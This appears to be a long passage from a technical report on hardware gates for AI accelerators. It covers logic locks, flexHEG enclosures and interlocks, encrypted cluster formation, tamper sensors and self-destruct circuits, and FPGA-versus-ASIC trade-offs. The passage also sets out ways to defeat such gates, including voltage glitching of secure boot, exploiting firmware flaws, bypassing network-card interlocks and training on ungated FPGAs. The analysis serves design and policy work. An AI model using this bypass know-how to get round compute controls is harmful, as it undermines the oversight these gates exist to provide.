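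The attacks that recover a hidden key would not work directly against Petrie's main design, because its private key is never on the chip. Its signature method has also had much more outside scrutiny than most logic-locking schemes. An attacker could still look for recognisable structures, and the design's thousands of identical blocks would be easy to spot. The owner of a finished chip would have to alter those blocks physically, while a dishonest foundry could change them before manufacture. Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a random sample of chips to detect such changes.

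Formal proofs and favourable tests by a lock's own designers are limited evidence that it is secure. Alkabani and Koushanfar described their first scheme as extremely resilient to the attacks they considered, and Koushanfar later added formal proofs in *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance* (2012). Such proofs cover only the attacks in their assumptions. Outsiders have often struggled to test logic-locking schemes because most have no public reference implementation, as *LockForge* (2025) points out. Petrie's design does not yet have a published circuit for others to attack.

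### What engineers have built

Engineers have made some of the gate's components. *ECC is Ready for RFID* (Hein, 2008) presents a small processor for elliptic-curve cryptography, the mathematics behind Petrie's signatures, as "a proof in silicon". The processor multiplies points using 163-bit numbers but does not perform a complete licence check. Ring oscillators and antifuses are also established circuit components.

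Other results come from design software. Wenger and Hutter used it to convert their processors into logic gates for a 130-nanometre process and simulated the power consumption. Alkabani and Koushanfar did the same kind of conversion for their 2007 lock, using standard test circuits with 12, 15 and 18 bits of added state, fewer than the 30 in their example. These results give useful estimates of size but can't show how a lock would behave across millions of manufactured chips.

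No complete security block of Petrie's type is publicly known to exist in silicon. A small test chip with a few dozen blocks could provide the first measurements of their delays, wiring and faults, and it would not need an AI accelerator.

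## Placing the gate around the chip

A chipmaker would have to redesign its accelerator to include security blocks. The flexHEG design, conceived by the researcher David Dalrymple, instead leaves most of the accelerator as it is and encloses it together with its gate. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) presents the concept as a set of security requirements. The hardware should protect data and enforce rules without giving anyone a hidden way to spy on the owner.

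A tamper-proof enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor that checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules. Data and instructions pass in and out through an interlock, where the guarantee processor can inspect or stop them. The enclosure keeps the owner from wiring around the interlock. Petrie and colleagues also allow for several accelerators sharing one enclosure and guarantee processor.

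The guarantee processor is easier to trust if it is separate from the accelerator. It can be much simpler, and its designers can publish it in full without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen processors and comparing them with the published design. Another option is to install processors from three manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree.

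### What the interlock can monitor

An accelerator in a large training run, viewed in isolation, appears to do little but multiply matrices. An interlock also has access to the data's sources and destinations, which can be used to identify the accelerators working on the same job. Its design does not depend on the accelerator's internal workings, so one design could suit chips from several manufacturers.

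The interlock can't observe the arithmetic, so Petrie and Aarne would have the developer's software declare each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor would read the inputs and result from the accelerator's memory, recompute a random sample of the operations and compare the results. Recomputing the work of one of the 192 cores on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU would take about 1/192 of the GPU's computing power. If the processor checked one operation in 192 and the owner falsified 1,000 operations, the chance of missing all of them would be (191/192)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.5%.

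If the software declared all its operations in advance, the guarantee processor could refuse a job before it started. This does not work for models such as mixture-of-experts, which use different parts of the network for different tokens. Their sequence of operations depends on the data, so the software has to declare operations as they happen.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations per second. With 100,000 accelerators on one job, the full record would grow by 1 GB every second, too much for each guarantee processor to store. Each processor would instead have to keep a summary, such as the log used to count operations across chips.

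### Forming an encrypted cluster

Before accelerators exchange data, their guarantee processors have to confirm that the device at the other end also has a gate. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, every device has an ID and its own public and private keys:

1. The developer declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor uses this plan to list the devices that its accelerator will send data to.
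3. It asks an outside authoriser for permission to contact them. If the authoriser agrees, it returns a signed approval and the recipients' public keys. The approval can limit the connection's speed or duration.
4. The guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to that recipient.
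6. Each recipient decrypts the session key with its private key and can check that the authoriser approved the connection.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

A decentralised version replaces step 3 with a table of public keys on each device. The cluster can then form without an authoriser, but no outside party approves its size or learns about it.

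The protocol uses public-key cryptography only for setup, because encrypting bulk data with session keys is much faster. Even setup could become a burden in a large cluster. If each of 16,384 accelerators had to send data directly to every other, they would need to encrypt about 268 million copies of session keys.

Some network switches add gradients together in transit between accelerators. Such a switch would need its own guarantee processor, because it has to decrypt the gradients before adding them.

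An attacker who compromised one recipient could use the shared session key to forge the sender's messages as well as read them. To limit this, the sender could occasionally sign a digital fingerprint of its past messages with its private key.

### Refusing a computation

The authoriser can keep a cluster from forming by withholding approval. If it lets accelerator A send data to B but not to C, C never receives the session key and can't read A's data. C could still compute on its own unless its interlock also blocked new instructions, in which case it would go idle after finishing the ones it already had. A program that looped over data already in memory might keep running for a long time, but the interlock could keep the results from leaving the enclosure.

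The guarantee processor can also enforce licences. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each licence specifies a minimum firmware version, so the owner has to install updates to keep the accelerator running. With a protected real-time clock, the processor could enforce an expiry date too. A data diode, which carries data in only one direction, could bring licences into an isolated data center without letting any data out.

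Petrie and Aarne also consider a basic level of performance that no later update could take away. This would protect owners from a complete shutdown, but the level is hard to choose. A high level would weaken the gate, and a very low one would be almost worthless to owners. If the permanent version had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

### Position and data rate

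An interlock closer to the arithmetic units has to handle more traffic with less delay. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB/s with its memory, 900 GB/s with other GPUs over NVLink, and 128 GB/s over PCIe, which also connects it to the wider network.

| Position of the interlock | Traffic it could control | Data rate on an H100 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's die | Memory, NVLink and PCIe | Up to 3,000 GB/s for memory alone | Only the chip's designer can add it |
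| Beside the die, as a separate small chip | NVLink and PCIe | 900 GB/s and 128 GB/s | It competes for space close to the die |
| In the memory stack | Memory | 3,000 GB/s | Current stacks have little or no programmable logic |
| In the network card | Traffic to other servers | Up to 128 GB/s | NVLink traffic bypasses it |

An interlock on the die is the hardest to tamper with, because its signals stay inside the chip. One in the memory stack could suit many accelerators, since all the leading ones use stacked memory. Defence electronics already include a similar circuit. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Helios Secure Processor IP* describes one that sits between a processor and its memory controller and encrypts and authenticates every read and write. General Dynamics did not design the circuit for AI accelerators, so the document does not show whether the approach would work at 3,000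 GB/s.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for other companies to add an interlock. Data center operators can replace the card without changing the accelerator, and modern cards can already encrypt up to 100 GB/s. Amazon uses its own cards, called Nitro, to help isolate customers' virtual machines from one another.

The weakness of placing the gate here is that much of the work never reaches the card. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack connects 72 Blackwell GPUs over NVLink. At 40% of their peak speed, these GPUs could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six months without exchanging any data through a network card. Instructions from the server's own processor also bypass the card. An interlock in the card could therefore restrict large clusters but would not stop training on a single rack.

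### The cost of encryption

Data needs encryption wherever an attacker could reach the wires. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on accelerators that run finished models. It explains that an attacker can probe the connection to a separate memory chip, or remove the chip and read it before its contents fade. Memory in the same package as the accelerator is harder to reach, and some security analyses treat the two as equally trusted. Encrypting memory traffic may therefore be unnecessary if the enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and its memory.

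Petrie and Aarne's figure of roughly 3% for NVLink is one of three estimates they made for AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and detects changes to it. They assume 50 operations per byte for encryption and 25 for detecting changes. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit integers, so encrypting *B* bytes per second would take up this share of its computing power:

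75*B* / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>).

| Encrypted traffic | Data rate | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

The paper's formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory figure of 3,000 GB/s, but its answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s. The paper also rounds the number of encryption operations down from 56 to 50. Without this rounding, all three shares would be about an eighth higher.

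Real accelerators can encrypt data with dedicated circuits, so encryption mainly slows communication. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured this slowdown by running the same jobs on a server with eight B200s, with NVIDIA's confidential computing mode on and off. The mode encrypts traffic over both PCIe and NVLink.

| Measurement | Effect of the protection |
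|---|---|
| Copying data between GPUs over NVLink | 11–18% less bandwidth |
| Small write to another GPU | 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7 |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% overhead |
| Inference with suitable software settings | About 1–3% overhead |
| Inference with unsuitable settings | 30–40% overhead |

The arithmetic ran at almost full speed, and all of the training overhead came from encrypted communication. Asad and Grunseid state a 10% loss of bandwidth for the operation that adds up gradients across GPUs, but the speeds they report, 185 GB/s without protection and 156 GB/s with it, amount to a 16% loss. Each transfer therefore takes about 19% longer, so a training step that spent half its time on transfers would take almost 10% longer.

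Much of the slowdown in inference came from sending commands. Each command took 15.7 microseconds to send to a protected GPU, compared with 3.45 for an unprotected one. In a test that sent 181 commands for each step, the protected GPU took 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4%. An interlock that inspected every instruction could cause similar delays, and bundling might reduce them too.

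The PCIe results differ most from the estimate. Encrypting this traffic should need little computing power, but NVIDIA's software does it on one CPU core per GPU. This limited transfers to about 10 GB/s, compared with more than 50 GB/s without encryption. It mainly slowed model loading, because the parameters stayed in the GPU's memory afterward.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% where regulation requires it and 20% with high-level support. The measured overhead for training exceeds 5%, and a flexHEG device's own checks would add more. Asad and Grunseid did not measure encrypted traffic between servers, which large training runs need.

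Authenticating only a secret random sample of the data would take less computation. The other blocks would carry fake signatures, and an attacker could not tell which signatures were real. If the recipient checked one block in 100, an attacker who altered 500 blocks would escape detection about 0.7% of the time. But the data would travel unencrypted, so this method could not limit which accelerators could read it.

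Confidential computing can also interfere with monitoring. Petrie and Aarne found in 2025 that NVIDIA's version blocked other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. In the 2026 tests, NVIDIA's version also disabled detailed profiling of the programs running on the GPU. Another company's guarantee processor would probably need NVIDIA's help to get this information.

### Detecting and responding to tampering

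A tamper-evident enclosure could be enough if inspectors only wanted to verify how an owner had used his accelerators. A gate must also stop an owner who breaks the rules openly. That requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the accelerator before an attacker can remove the gate.

A common type of sensor is a mesh of fine conductive tracks in the enclosure's walls. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through the mesh. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues write that drawbacks often hamper the adoption of such enclosures.

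A physically unclonable function (PUF) can protect a secret without a battery. It measures tiny manufacturing differences in a component and turns them into a digital key, so the device does not need to store the key. If the component is the enclosure's mesh, drilling through it changes the measurements and destroys the key. Generating the key can take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining PUFs with active sensors.

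A device that lost its key could not sign statements or join an encrypted cluster, but its accelerator might still compute if an attacker removed the interlock. To prevent this, the manufacturer could encrypt the accelerator's firmware so that only the PUF's key would decrypt it. Petrie and Aarne warn that one leaked copy of the unencrypted firmware could then unlock every accelerator of that type.

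A circuit from the University of Vermont and the chipmaker Marvell physically destroys the source of the key. Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues presented it at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction and 3.48×10<sup>−5</sup> Bit Error Rate* (2024). Harper's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* describes its two methods, which both use excessive voltage. One pushes metal atoms out of place until gaps open in the wires. The other applies 2.5 volts to transistors designed for less than 1 volt, which causes short circuits.

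The team demonstrated the circuit on a 3-nanometre test chip. At the error rate given in the paper's title, about one bit in 29,000 reads incorrectly. If the errors were independent, a 256-bit key would contain an error about 0.9% of the time, so the device would need error correction to reproduce the key reliably. Marvell describes the technology as self-destructing encryption keys. Destroying the key could disable an accelerator only if the accelerator needed it to run.

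An enclosure could also destroy the accelerator's circuits. Petrie and Aarne suggest discharging large capacitors into the chip, which might work on existing accelerators. New accelerators could include thousands or millions of antifuses that disable the chip when changed. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

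### Removing heat

A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to leave the enclosure. If the protective layer is between the chip and its cooling plate, even a thermal resistance of 0.01 °C per watt makes the chip 12 °C hotter at full power. The layer therefore has to be very thin and conduct heat well.

Putting the cooling plate inside the enclosure avoids this problem, but air or liquid then has to carry the heat out. Air could flow through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, while radio sensors check the foam's shape. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no coolant would have to cross the boundary.

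Larger enclosures are easier to design because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack, but they have more heat to remove. In a rack of 72 B200s, the GPUs alone give off about 86 kilowatts of heat.

### Maintenance and false alarms

A larger enclosure also contains more parts that can fail. The table uses an assumed rate of six hardware faults a day among 16,384 GPUs, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 run. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions in that run.

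| GPUs in one enclosure | Expected hardware faults per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 1.1 |
| 72 | 9.6 |

A restart might fix some faults, and others would be in equipment outside the enclosure, so technicians would not have to open it after every fault. Still, a sealed rack would gradually lose working GPUs, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares. Spares would be easier to include in an NVL72 rack, where all the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

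False alarms would add to these failures. If a sensor fault erased an accelerator's keys, the accelerator would drop out of its cluster and interrupt the job. The operator would have to replace it and restart the job from the last checkpoint. This would first look like an ordinary GPU failure, but the accelerator would still be unable to prove its identity after being rebooted. If the response destroyed the circuits, the owner would lose the accelerator permanently.

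If one enclosure in 1,000 triggered by mistake each year, a data center with 100,000 separately enclosed GPUs would lose about two GPUs a week, compared with about 37 ordinary hardware faults a day at the rate assumed above. The cost would be small, but an owner could hide tampering among so many failures. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently signal that it is intact, so that investigators could look into any that stopped signaling.

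Simultaneous false alarms would be more serious. If a coolant pump failed, the sudden heat might trigger the temperature sensors throughout a rack and destroy all its GPUs. Requiring several sensors to agree would reduce this risk but could help an attacker who disabled some of them. Petrie and Aarne favour sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so a single faulty sensor could destroy an accelerator.

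### Prototypes in 2025 and 2026

No complete flexHEG device is publicly known, but engineers have built some of its parts. Encrypted communication is the most advanced, since NVIDIA already sells GPUs that encrypt NVLink traffic. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends encryption across a whole rack. These products could protect the traffic in a flexHEG cluster, but they lack an outside authoriser to decide which GPUs may join.

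Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use. These measurements could help a guarantee processor recognise the type of work or check other measurements. The prototype measures from outside the data path, so it could not block data as an interlock would.

The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement for the company, jonathan h states that its product prevents attackers from modifying chips at the nanometre scale or disabling gates on them. The advertisement is for engineers to design sensor layers and conductive tracks, and it includes no test results.

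Other researchers have tested a destructive response. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports eight trials with small explosive charges on NVIDIA P100 GPUs, an older data-center model. Four trials destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. Each trial used a different arrangement, so the results can't show how reliably any one arrangement would work. None of the trials included a tamper sensor. The trials required permits and licensed specialists, and a commercial version would need a container to protect technicians if the charge went off by mistake.

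## Choosing between fixed circuits, FPGAs, firmware and software

Wherever a gate sits, its designers also have to choose what to build it from. They have four main options:

- Fixed circuits are part of a chip's layout, so nobody can change them after manufacture. A chip whose circuits serve one fixed purpose is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC).
- A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that engineers can rearrange into different circuits by loading a configuration file.
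- Firmware runs on small processors that the accelerator already contains.
- Software runs on the server's main processor, which sends work to the accelerator.

| | Fixed circuits | FPGA | Firmware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can keep up with the fastest data paths | About a third of the speed of the same circuit in an ASIC | Enough for occasional checks, such as licences | Enough for logs and checks on whole jobs |
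| Changing the rule | Needs a new chip | New configuration file | Signed update | Ordinary update |
| Resistance to the owner | Highest | Depends on protecting the configuration and the connection to the accelerator | Moderate | Low, because the owner can run other software |
| Audit | Auditors have to take sample chips apart | Public configuration on a uniform chip | Difficult on a proprietary chip | Easy if the code is public |
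| Time until ready | 1–4 years | Probably 1–3 years | 3–12 months | Shortest |

### Evidence from software

Software can give an auditor good evidence of what a machine ran. Petrie and Aarne describe tools that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing in 2025. In EQTY Lab's approach, secret keys in the server's processor and GPU sign a record of the software that the machine starts with. A temporary key signs any code or data that the machine later loads for training. The developer gives the auditor detailed logs to check against the signatures.

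But the owner decides which runs to record, and can restart the machine with ordinary training software, which leaves no record and runs at full speed. The auditor may later notice that evidence is missing, but the run could be over by then.

Firmware can use this evidence to gate computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an accelerator's next licence could depend on auditors receiving evidence that its recent work followed the rules. The evidence would have to account for every clock cycle the previous licence allowed. Otherwise, the owner could record a lawful job that used 10% of those cycles and use the other 90% for an unrecorded one.

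### Firmware against fixed circuits

Firmware is harder to bypass than software because secure boot rejects code without the manufacturer's signature. The owner could still attack secure boot by replacing the firmware and disturbing the chip's voltage exactly when it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this can accept the replacement firmware. Repeating the check several times makes the attack harder.

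The security researcher Rohlf (2024) compares hardware and firmware in a critique of the CNAS and RAND proposals. A hardware-only gate would be harder to defeat, but it would cost more per chip and be difficult to update. On the accelerator's die, it would also take up space that could hold more cores. A firmware gate would be cheaper and could enforce more complicated rules. But firmware often contains memory errors, partly because programmers usually write it in C, which does little to prevent them. Rohlf expects a hostile state to extract the firmware, search it for flaws and try to steal the source code.

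His main test is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If developing an attack costs *F* and applying it to each chip costs *c*, unlocking *N* chips costs

*F* + *cN*.

Suppose an attacker spends $10 million to find a firmware flaw and $10 per chip to exploit it. Unlocking 10,000 chips costs $10.1 million, or about $1,000 each. If the attacker instead needs $20,000 of laboratory work per chip to extract a different key from each one, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $200 million. Rohlf concludes that the cost of an attack should at best grow in proportion to the number of chips, and that either kind of gate must be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

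This test doesn't always favour hardware. A design error in a fixed circuit is present in every copy, and the manufacturer can't correct it with an update. Lee and colleagues explain that side-channel leaks, such as those through power use, come from the physics of circuits, so designers can defend against them but can't simply remove them. Firmware is easier to repair in principle, but Rohlf notes that the chip is in the hands of an adversary, who may not want it repaired.

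*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets a lower standard for firmware, proposing it as a supplement to export controls that would reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips. An imperfect gate can do that if it makes smuggling less profitable. Such a gate would be much less useful against a developer who needs 10,000 chips for one run and can afford to search for a flaw that all the chips share.

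### Development estimates

Published estimates agree that firmware would be ready first, but they cover different stages of the work.

| Method | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version | Development | Petrie |
| Firmware | 12 months | Development and delivery, in the best case | Petrie |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | Lead time | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
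| New silicon | 18 months to 4 years | Development by leading chip companies | CNAS |
| New silicon | 1–4 years | Changing all the leading accelerator designs | Petrie and Aarne |
| New silicon | 2–5 years | Development, and production until the new chips dominate | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |

These figures are all uncertain. Petrie calls his firmware estimate rough because the work depends on chip details that manufacturers don't publish. Petrie and Aarne also call their estimate for new silicon rough. NVIDIA does not disclose its design schedules, so they could cite only unnamed sources, who said a major change takes three years from design to release.

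The estimates are also not all independent, because Petrie's figure of two to four years for a hardware version comes from CNAS, and Ansari repeats the CNAS range. None of the estimates is based on a finished gate. Petrie wrote in April 2024 that existing chips might support licensing within a year, but as of December 2026 no accelerator was publicly known to do so. His estimate assumes a manufacturer that wants to build the gate, so the absence of one does not show that the engineering takes longer than he estimated.

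There is no separate time estimate for an FPGA gate. The closest guide is the range of one to three years for an added processor, because designers could buy the FPGA ready-made but would still have to connect it securely to the accelerator and enclose both.

### The gap between FPGAs and ASICs

An FPGA performs logic with small lookup tables, which store the correct output for every combination of inputs. Programmable wiring connects the tables. In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) provide the most widely used measurement of the overhead of this flexibility. They implemented the same set of circuits on an Altera Stratix II FPGA and as ASIC designs, both using 90-nanometre technology.

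| FPGA compared with ASIC | Area | Delay | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits using only lookup tables and basic storage | 35 times | 3.4 times | 14 times |
| Circuits also using built-in multipliers and memory | 18 times | 3.0 times | 7.1 times |

Dynamic power is the power circuits use when their signals change. The figures are averages, and the area ratio for circuits without built-in blocks ranged from 17 to 54. The delays are for the fastest grade of FPGA. The slowest grade may be a fairer comparison because manufacturers design ASICs for the worst conditions. With that grade, the delay for circuits without built-in blocks rose to 4.6 times the ASIC delay.

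Most of the extra area comes from the wiring. In a model of another commercial FPGA, Kuon and Rose found that the lookup tables and storage elements took up only 3.4% of the area, which by itself implies a ratio of about 29. The wiring also causes much of the delay. *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025) reports that signals in realistic designs often spend two to five times as long in the wiring as in the logic.

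Built-in blocks narrow the gap between FPGAs and ASICs for neural networks. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, compared FPGA and ASIC versions of the same three designs for running image-recognition networks. The FPGA versions took up 8.7 times the area on average, and the ASIC versions were 2.8 to 6.3 times as fast when memory speed did not limit them. The ASICs might have done better still with designs made for them. The FPGA also benefited from a newer manufacturing process, 20 nanometres against 28.

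*Design-Space Exploration of Post-Quantum Cryptography Acceleration on an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) reports that a small engine for cryptography that should resist quantum computers would have a clock speed 1.7 to 2.7 times as high in an ASIC as on FPGAs. The ASIC figures come from design software and a model of a 7-nanometre process, while the FPGAs use older technology, so the gap would probably be smaller on equal technology.

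### What an FPGA gate could keep up with

The gap matters most where a gate must process all the data on a link. The FPGA designs that Boutros and colleagues tested ran at 186 to 345 megahertz (MHz). A circuit that receives *R* bytes per second and runs at *f* cycles per second must process *R*/*f* bytes per cycle. The table compares an FPGA at 300 MHz with a fixed circuit at 1.7 GHz, the clock speed of an H100.

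| Data | Rate on an H100 | FPGA at 300 MHz | Fixed circuit at 1.7 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory traffic | 3,000 GB/s | 10,000 bytes per cycle | 1,765 bytes per cycle |
| NVLink traffic | 900 GB/s | 3,000 bytes per cycle | 529 bytes per cycle |
| PCIe traffic | 128 GB/s | 427 bytes per cycle | 75 bytes per cycle |
| Declared operations | 10 kilobytes per second | 1 byte every 30,000 cycles | 1 byte every 170,000 cycles |

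AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. If each encryption circuit finished one block per cycle, encrypting NVLink traffic would take 188 circuits on the FPGA and 34 at the higher clock speed. With Kuon and Rose's area ratio of 35, the FPGA's encryption circuits would take up almost 200 times as much area as the ASIC's. An FPGA with built-in encryption circuits would do better, but those circuits would be as fixed as an ASIC's.

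Adding reconfigurable logic to the accelerator itself would also take up a lot of chip area. Ten thousand security blocks with a complete signature check take up about 0.8% of an H100 as fixed circuits. In reconfigurable logic, which needs 35 times the area, they would take up 28%.

Checking rules is much less demanding. With 30,000 cycles for each byte of declarations, an FPGA has ample time to update a log or compare a total with a limit. Recomputing a sample of the accelerator's work is harder. Rechecking one in every 192 operations of a Blackwell GPU running at full speed would take more than 10 trillion operations per second. The fastest FPGA design in the neural-network study performed about 3 trillion per second when it processed images in batches, so the FPGA would have to check a smaller sample.

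Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs for rule checking mainly because outsiders can audit them. The designers can publish the configuration file, and the chip's repeating structure might make unauthorised changes easier to find. Someone who tampers with a chip during manufacture has to know which part will make the important decision. The gate's designers can make this hard to predict by loading different configurations that do the same job but make the decision in a different place on each chip.

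An auditor also has to know that the gate is running the published file. The FPGA therefore needs the same protections as firmware, including signed files and a way to reject old versions. It should not run other customers' circuits, because Lee and colleagues describe attacks in which one user of a shared FPGA spies on another's circuit or disrupts it.

### Training on ungated hardware

If only specialised accelerators have gates, a developer could try to train on FPGAs or ordinary processors instead. FPGAs look competitive with GPUs in several comparisons. In *Cruella* (2026), an NVIDIA A40 GPU generated text for a single user 2.7 times as fast as an FPGA board but used 1.75 times as much energy per token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an FPGA system that was six times as energy-efficient as an older NVIDIA V100S GPU.

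These results are for inference with one request at a time, which leaves a GPU's arithmetic units mostly idle. Training keeps them busy because the GPU uses each parameter for many examples at once. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) likewise finds that GPUs keep their lead in total output with large batches.

Training experiments on FPGAs have used small models. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) reports about 1.3 times lower energy use than ordinary training on a GPU, based partly on estimates from design software. Its method compresses the model so that training needs much less memory. The paper also cites an earlier FPGA system that was 4.5 times as energy-efficient as an NVIDIA V100 in training ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network. These results don't show that the advantage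 would hold for a model with billions of parameters.

A worked example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold, on 10,000 chips.

- An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 396 trillion operations per second and uses 700 watts.
- The FPGA performs 3 trillion per second, the batch rate measured by Boutros and colleagues, and uses an assumed 50 watts.
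- An ordinary processor is assumed to have 64 cores, each performing 64 operations per cycle at 2.5 GHz. At 40% of its peak speed it performs 4.1 trillion operations per second, and it uses 350 watts.

The running time is 10<sup>25</sup> divided by the combined speed of the 10,000 chips.

| Hardware | Time with 10,000 chips | Energy used by the chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
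| H100 | 29 days | 4.9 gigawatt-hours | 10,000 |
| FPGA | 10.6 years | 46 gigawatt-hours | 1.3 million |
| Ordinary processor | 7.7 years | 237 gigawatt-hours | 970,000 |

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the FPGAs would cost about $4.6 million, which a large developer could easily afford. Obtaining and connecting more than a million chips would be harder. The example also overstates how fast the FPGAs would train a model, because their speed was measured with low-precision arithmetic that suits inference, and the time the chips spend communicating is ignored. Programming FPGAs is also difficult and, according to *Beyond the GPU* (2025), takes specialised expertise.

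Newer hardware would narrow the gap. The FPGA in the example is from the 2010s, but an FPGA ten times as fast would still require about 130,000 chips to finish in 29 days. Some recent server processors have matrix multiplication units, which could also speed up training roughly tenfold, so a regulator might have to treat those processors as accelerators.

Smaller training runs are easier to move to FPGAs. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, which 10,000 of the older FPGAs could perform in about six months if memory and communication did not slow them down. A gate on accelerators alone would therefore be more effective at preventing the largest runs than at stopping a determined developer from training a model the size of Covenant-72B.

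### Rules and algorithms that go out of date

Regulations can change faster than chips. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 introduced reporting duties for computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The government revoked the order in January 2025, as Ansari recounts. If a chipmaker had started building those limits into a new design when the order appeared, and the work had taken three years, the chip would have gone on sale 21 months after the rule ended.

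A limit on the size of training runs also becomes outdated. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and an estimate that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the limit covers only 20 months of growth. A chip with a permanent limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would soon block runs that regulators wanted to allow. Replacing 100,000 such chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion.

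Licensing avoids much of this problem because officials can change the conditions for a licence without changing the chip, although the signature check can still become obsolete.

SHA-1, the hash function in Wenger and Hutter's 2011 circuits, shows how this can happen. A signature covers only the fingerprint that the hash function produces from a message. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google created two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. An owner who could create two such licences might persuade the authoriser to sign the one with a small allowance, then attach the signature to the one with a large allowance. A manufacturer could replace SHA-1 in firmware with an update, but a chip with the 2011 circuit would depend on SHA-1 for as long as it remained in use.

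Quantum computers could cause the same problem for the elliptic-curve signatures in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The paper warns that quantum-resistant replacements are still under review, so fixing a single one in silicon would also be risky. Putting several signature methods on each chip, as the paper recommends, reduces this risk.

Making a rule unchangeable also protects it from anyone who would use an update to weaken it, such as a thief with the signing keys or a later government that no longer wants the restriction. The choice of which parts to make permanent therefore depends partly on who can be trusted to update them.

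### Combining fixed and changeable parts

A gate can divide its work among the four methods. Fixed circuits are best for simple tasks that must be fast or hard to tamper with, and firmware, an FPGA or software can handle the tasks most likely to need changes.

| Task | Suitable form | What can change later |
|---|---|---|
| Counting down the allowance and stopping the chip | Fixed circuits | Nothing |
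| Encrypting traffic between accelerators | Fixed circuits | The keys, but not the algorithm |
| Checking signatures on licences and updates | Fixed circuits with at least two unrelated algorithms | The approved signers, if the fixed keys authorise a change |
| Counting operations across chips and applying limits | Firmware or an FPGA on a separate guarantee processor | The rule and its thresholds |
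| Recording jobs and preparing evidence for auditors | Software | Everything |

Keeping the rule checker separate would let its designers revise it without redesigning the accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that strengthening security features on the AI chip itself might delay the whole chip, which conflicts with the manufacturer's commercial interests.

The fixed circuits should let the accelerator run only while it has a valid licence and the rule checker regularly sends its approval. If the rule checker fails or the owner disconnects it, the approvals stop and so does the accelerator. An attacker who takes control of the rule checker can send false approvals but can't create a licence. With one-day licences renewed halfway through, the attacker could keep breaking the rules for at most 36 hours after the authoriser noticed and stopped issuing licences.

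The rule checker would have to sign each approval and include a fresh nonce from the fixed circuits, so that an attacker could not forge approvals or reuse old ones.

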